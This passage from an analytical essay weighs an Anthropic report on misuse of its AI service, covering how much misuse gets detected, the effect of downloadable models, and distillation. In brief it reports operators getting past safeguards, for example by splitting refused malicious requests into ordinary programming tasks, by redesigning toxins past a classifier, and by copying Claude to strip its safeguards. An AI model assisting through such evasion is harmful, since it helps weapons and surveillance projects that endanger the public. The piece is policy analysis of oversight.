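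Misuse can be hard to identify even with the whole record available, as Anthropic's biology cases show. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins and venoms with little interference from the classifier, which Anthropic had built to stop novices from making known weapons. The company doesn't claim that these scientists meant any harm, so some of its five biology cases may not have been misuse.

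Anthropic is reporting on its own service, and outsiders can't check most of its findings. It competes with the Chinese companies it accuses of copying Claude, and it uses the biology cases to argue for data retention and trusted access, two policies it had already adopted. Still, many of its claims are specific enough to be embarrassing if they were false, and some of the cases show weaknesses in its own safeguards. For example, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator, who got more help by dividing the work into ordinary programming tasks.

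The report can't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches. Suppose 100 careless operators and 100 careful ones misuse a service, and the provider catches 90 of the careless ones and ten of the careful ones. Nine-tenths of the cases in its report will involve careless operators, even though the groups are the same size. If there were 1,000 careful operators and the provider still caught ten, its report would look the same, but it would have missed 1,000 operators in total instead of 100.

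For the same reason, the absence of Fable 5 is hard to interpret. Apart from one case of copying, none of the reported misuse involved Fable or Mythos models. Strong safeguards may have driven attackers away, as seems to have happened with the Chinese company Zhipu, whose staff gave up on Fable's cybersecurity skills and turned to models they considered less protected. But Fable was available for only about two months of the period, and the report would also omit any misuse that its classifiers did not detect.

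Operations discovered independently by outsiders could give a rough estimate of the share Anthropic catches. If outsiders reported ten operations and Anthropic had already found five of them, that would suggest it catches about half of the operations outsiders can see. Anthropic doesn't publish such a count, and outsiders probably notice propaganda and theft much more easily than a quiet research project.

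### Models that anyone can download

Auditing a hosted model can prevent only the harm that an attacker needs that model to cause. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of success with the hosted model's help and a 10% chance with the best model the attacker can download. Perfect auditing then reduces the chance of success by 20 percentage points. If a new downloadable model raises the 10% chance to 25%, perfect auditing reduces it by only five points. The benefit shrinks by three-quarters, while the provider's costs and false alarms stay the same.

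Several operators in Anthropic's report had prepared for losing access to Claude. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further design work but left the system in operation. The rocket builders in Yemen had made a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. The platform for life scientists used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, so an attacker doesn't always need to download a model.

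A company that trains its own model on Claude's answers can transfer some of Claude's abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic found that this can help a model gain dangerous biological or cybersecurity skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If the company then releases the model for download, no provider can audit how people use it. Detecting the copying may therefore delay misuse that providers could not observe.

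The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with it. *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicts that cheap models with powerful cybersecurity skills will arrive soon, and Anthropic wants its partners to prepare for them. If partners find and repair a flaw before then, attackers can't use the later models to exploit it against anyone who has installed the repair. Some of these skills are already available in other models. DIGIT reported that the models able to find the flaws behind Fable 5's suspension included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

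Biology may offer fewer such repairs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. If so, keeping a hosted model away from attackers for another year helps less than it would in cybersecurity, unless people use the year to develop treatments and vaccines.
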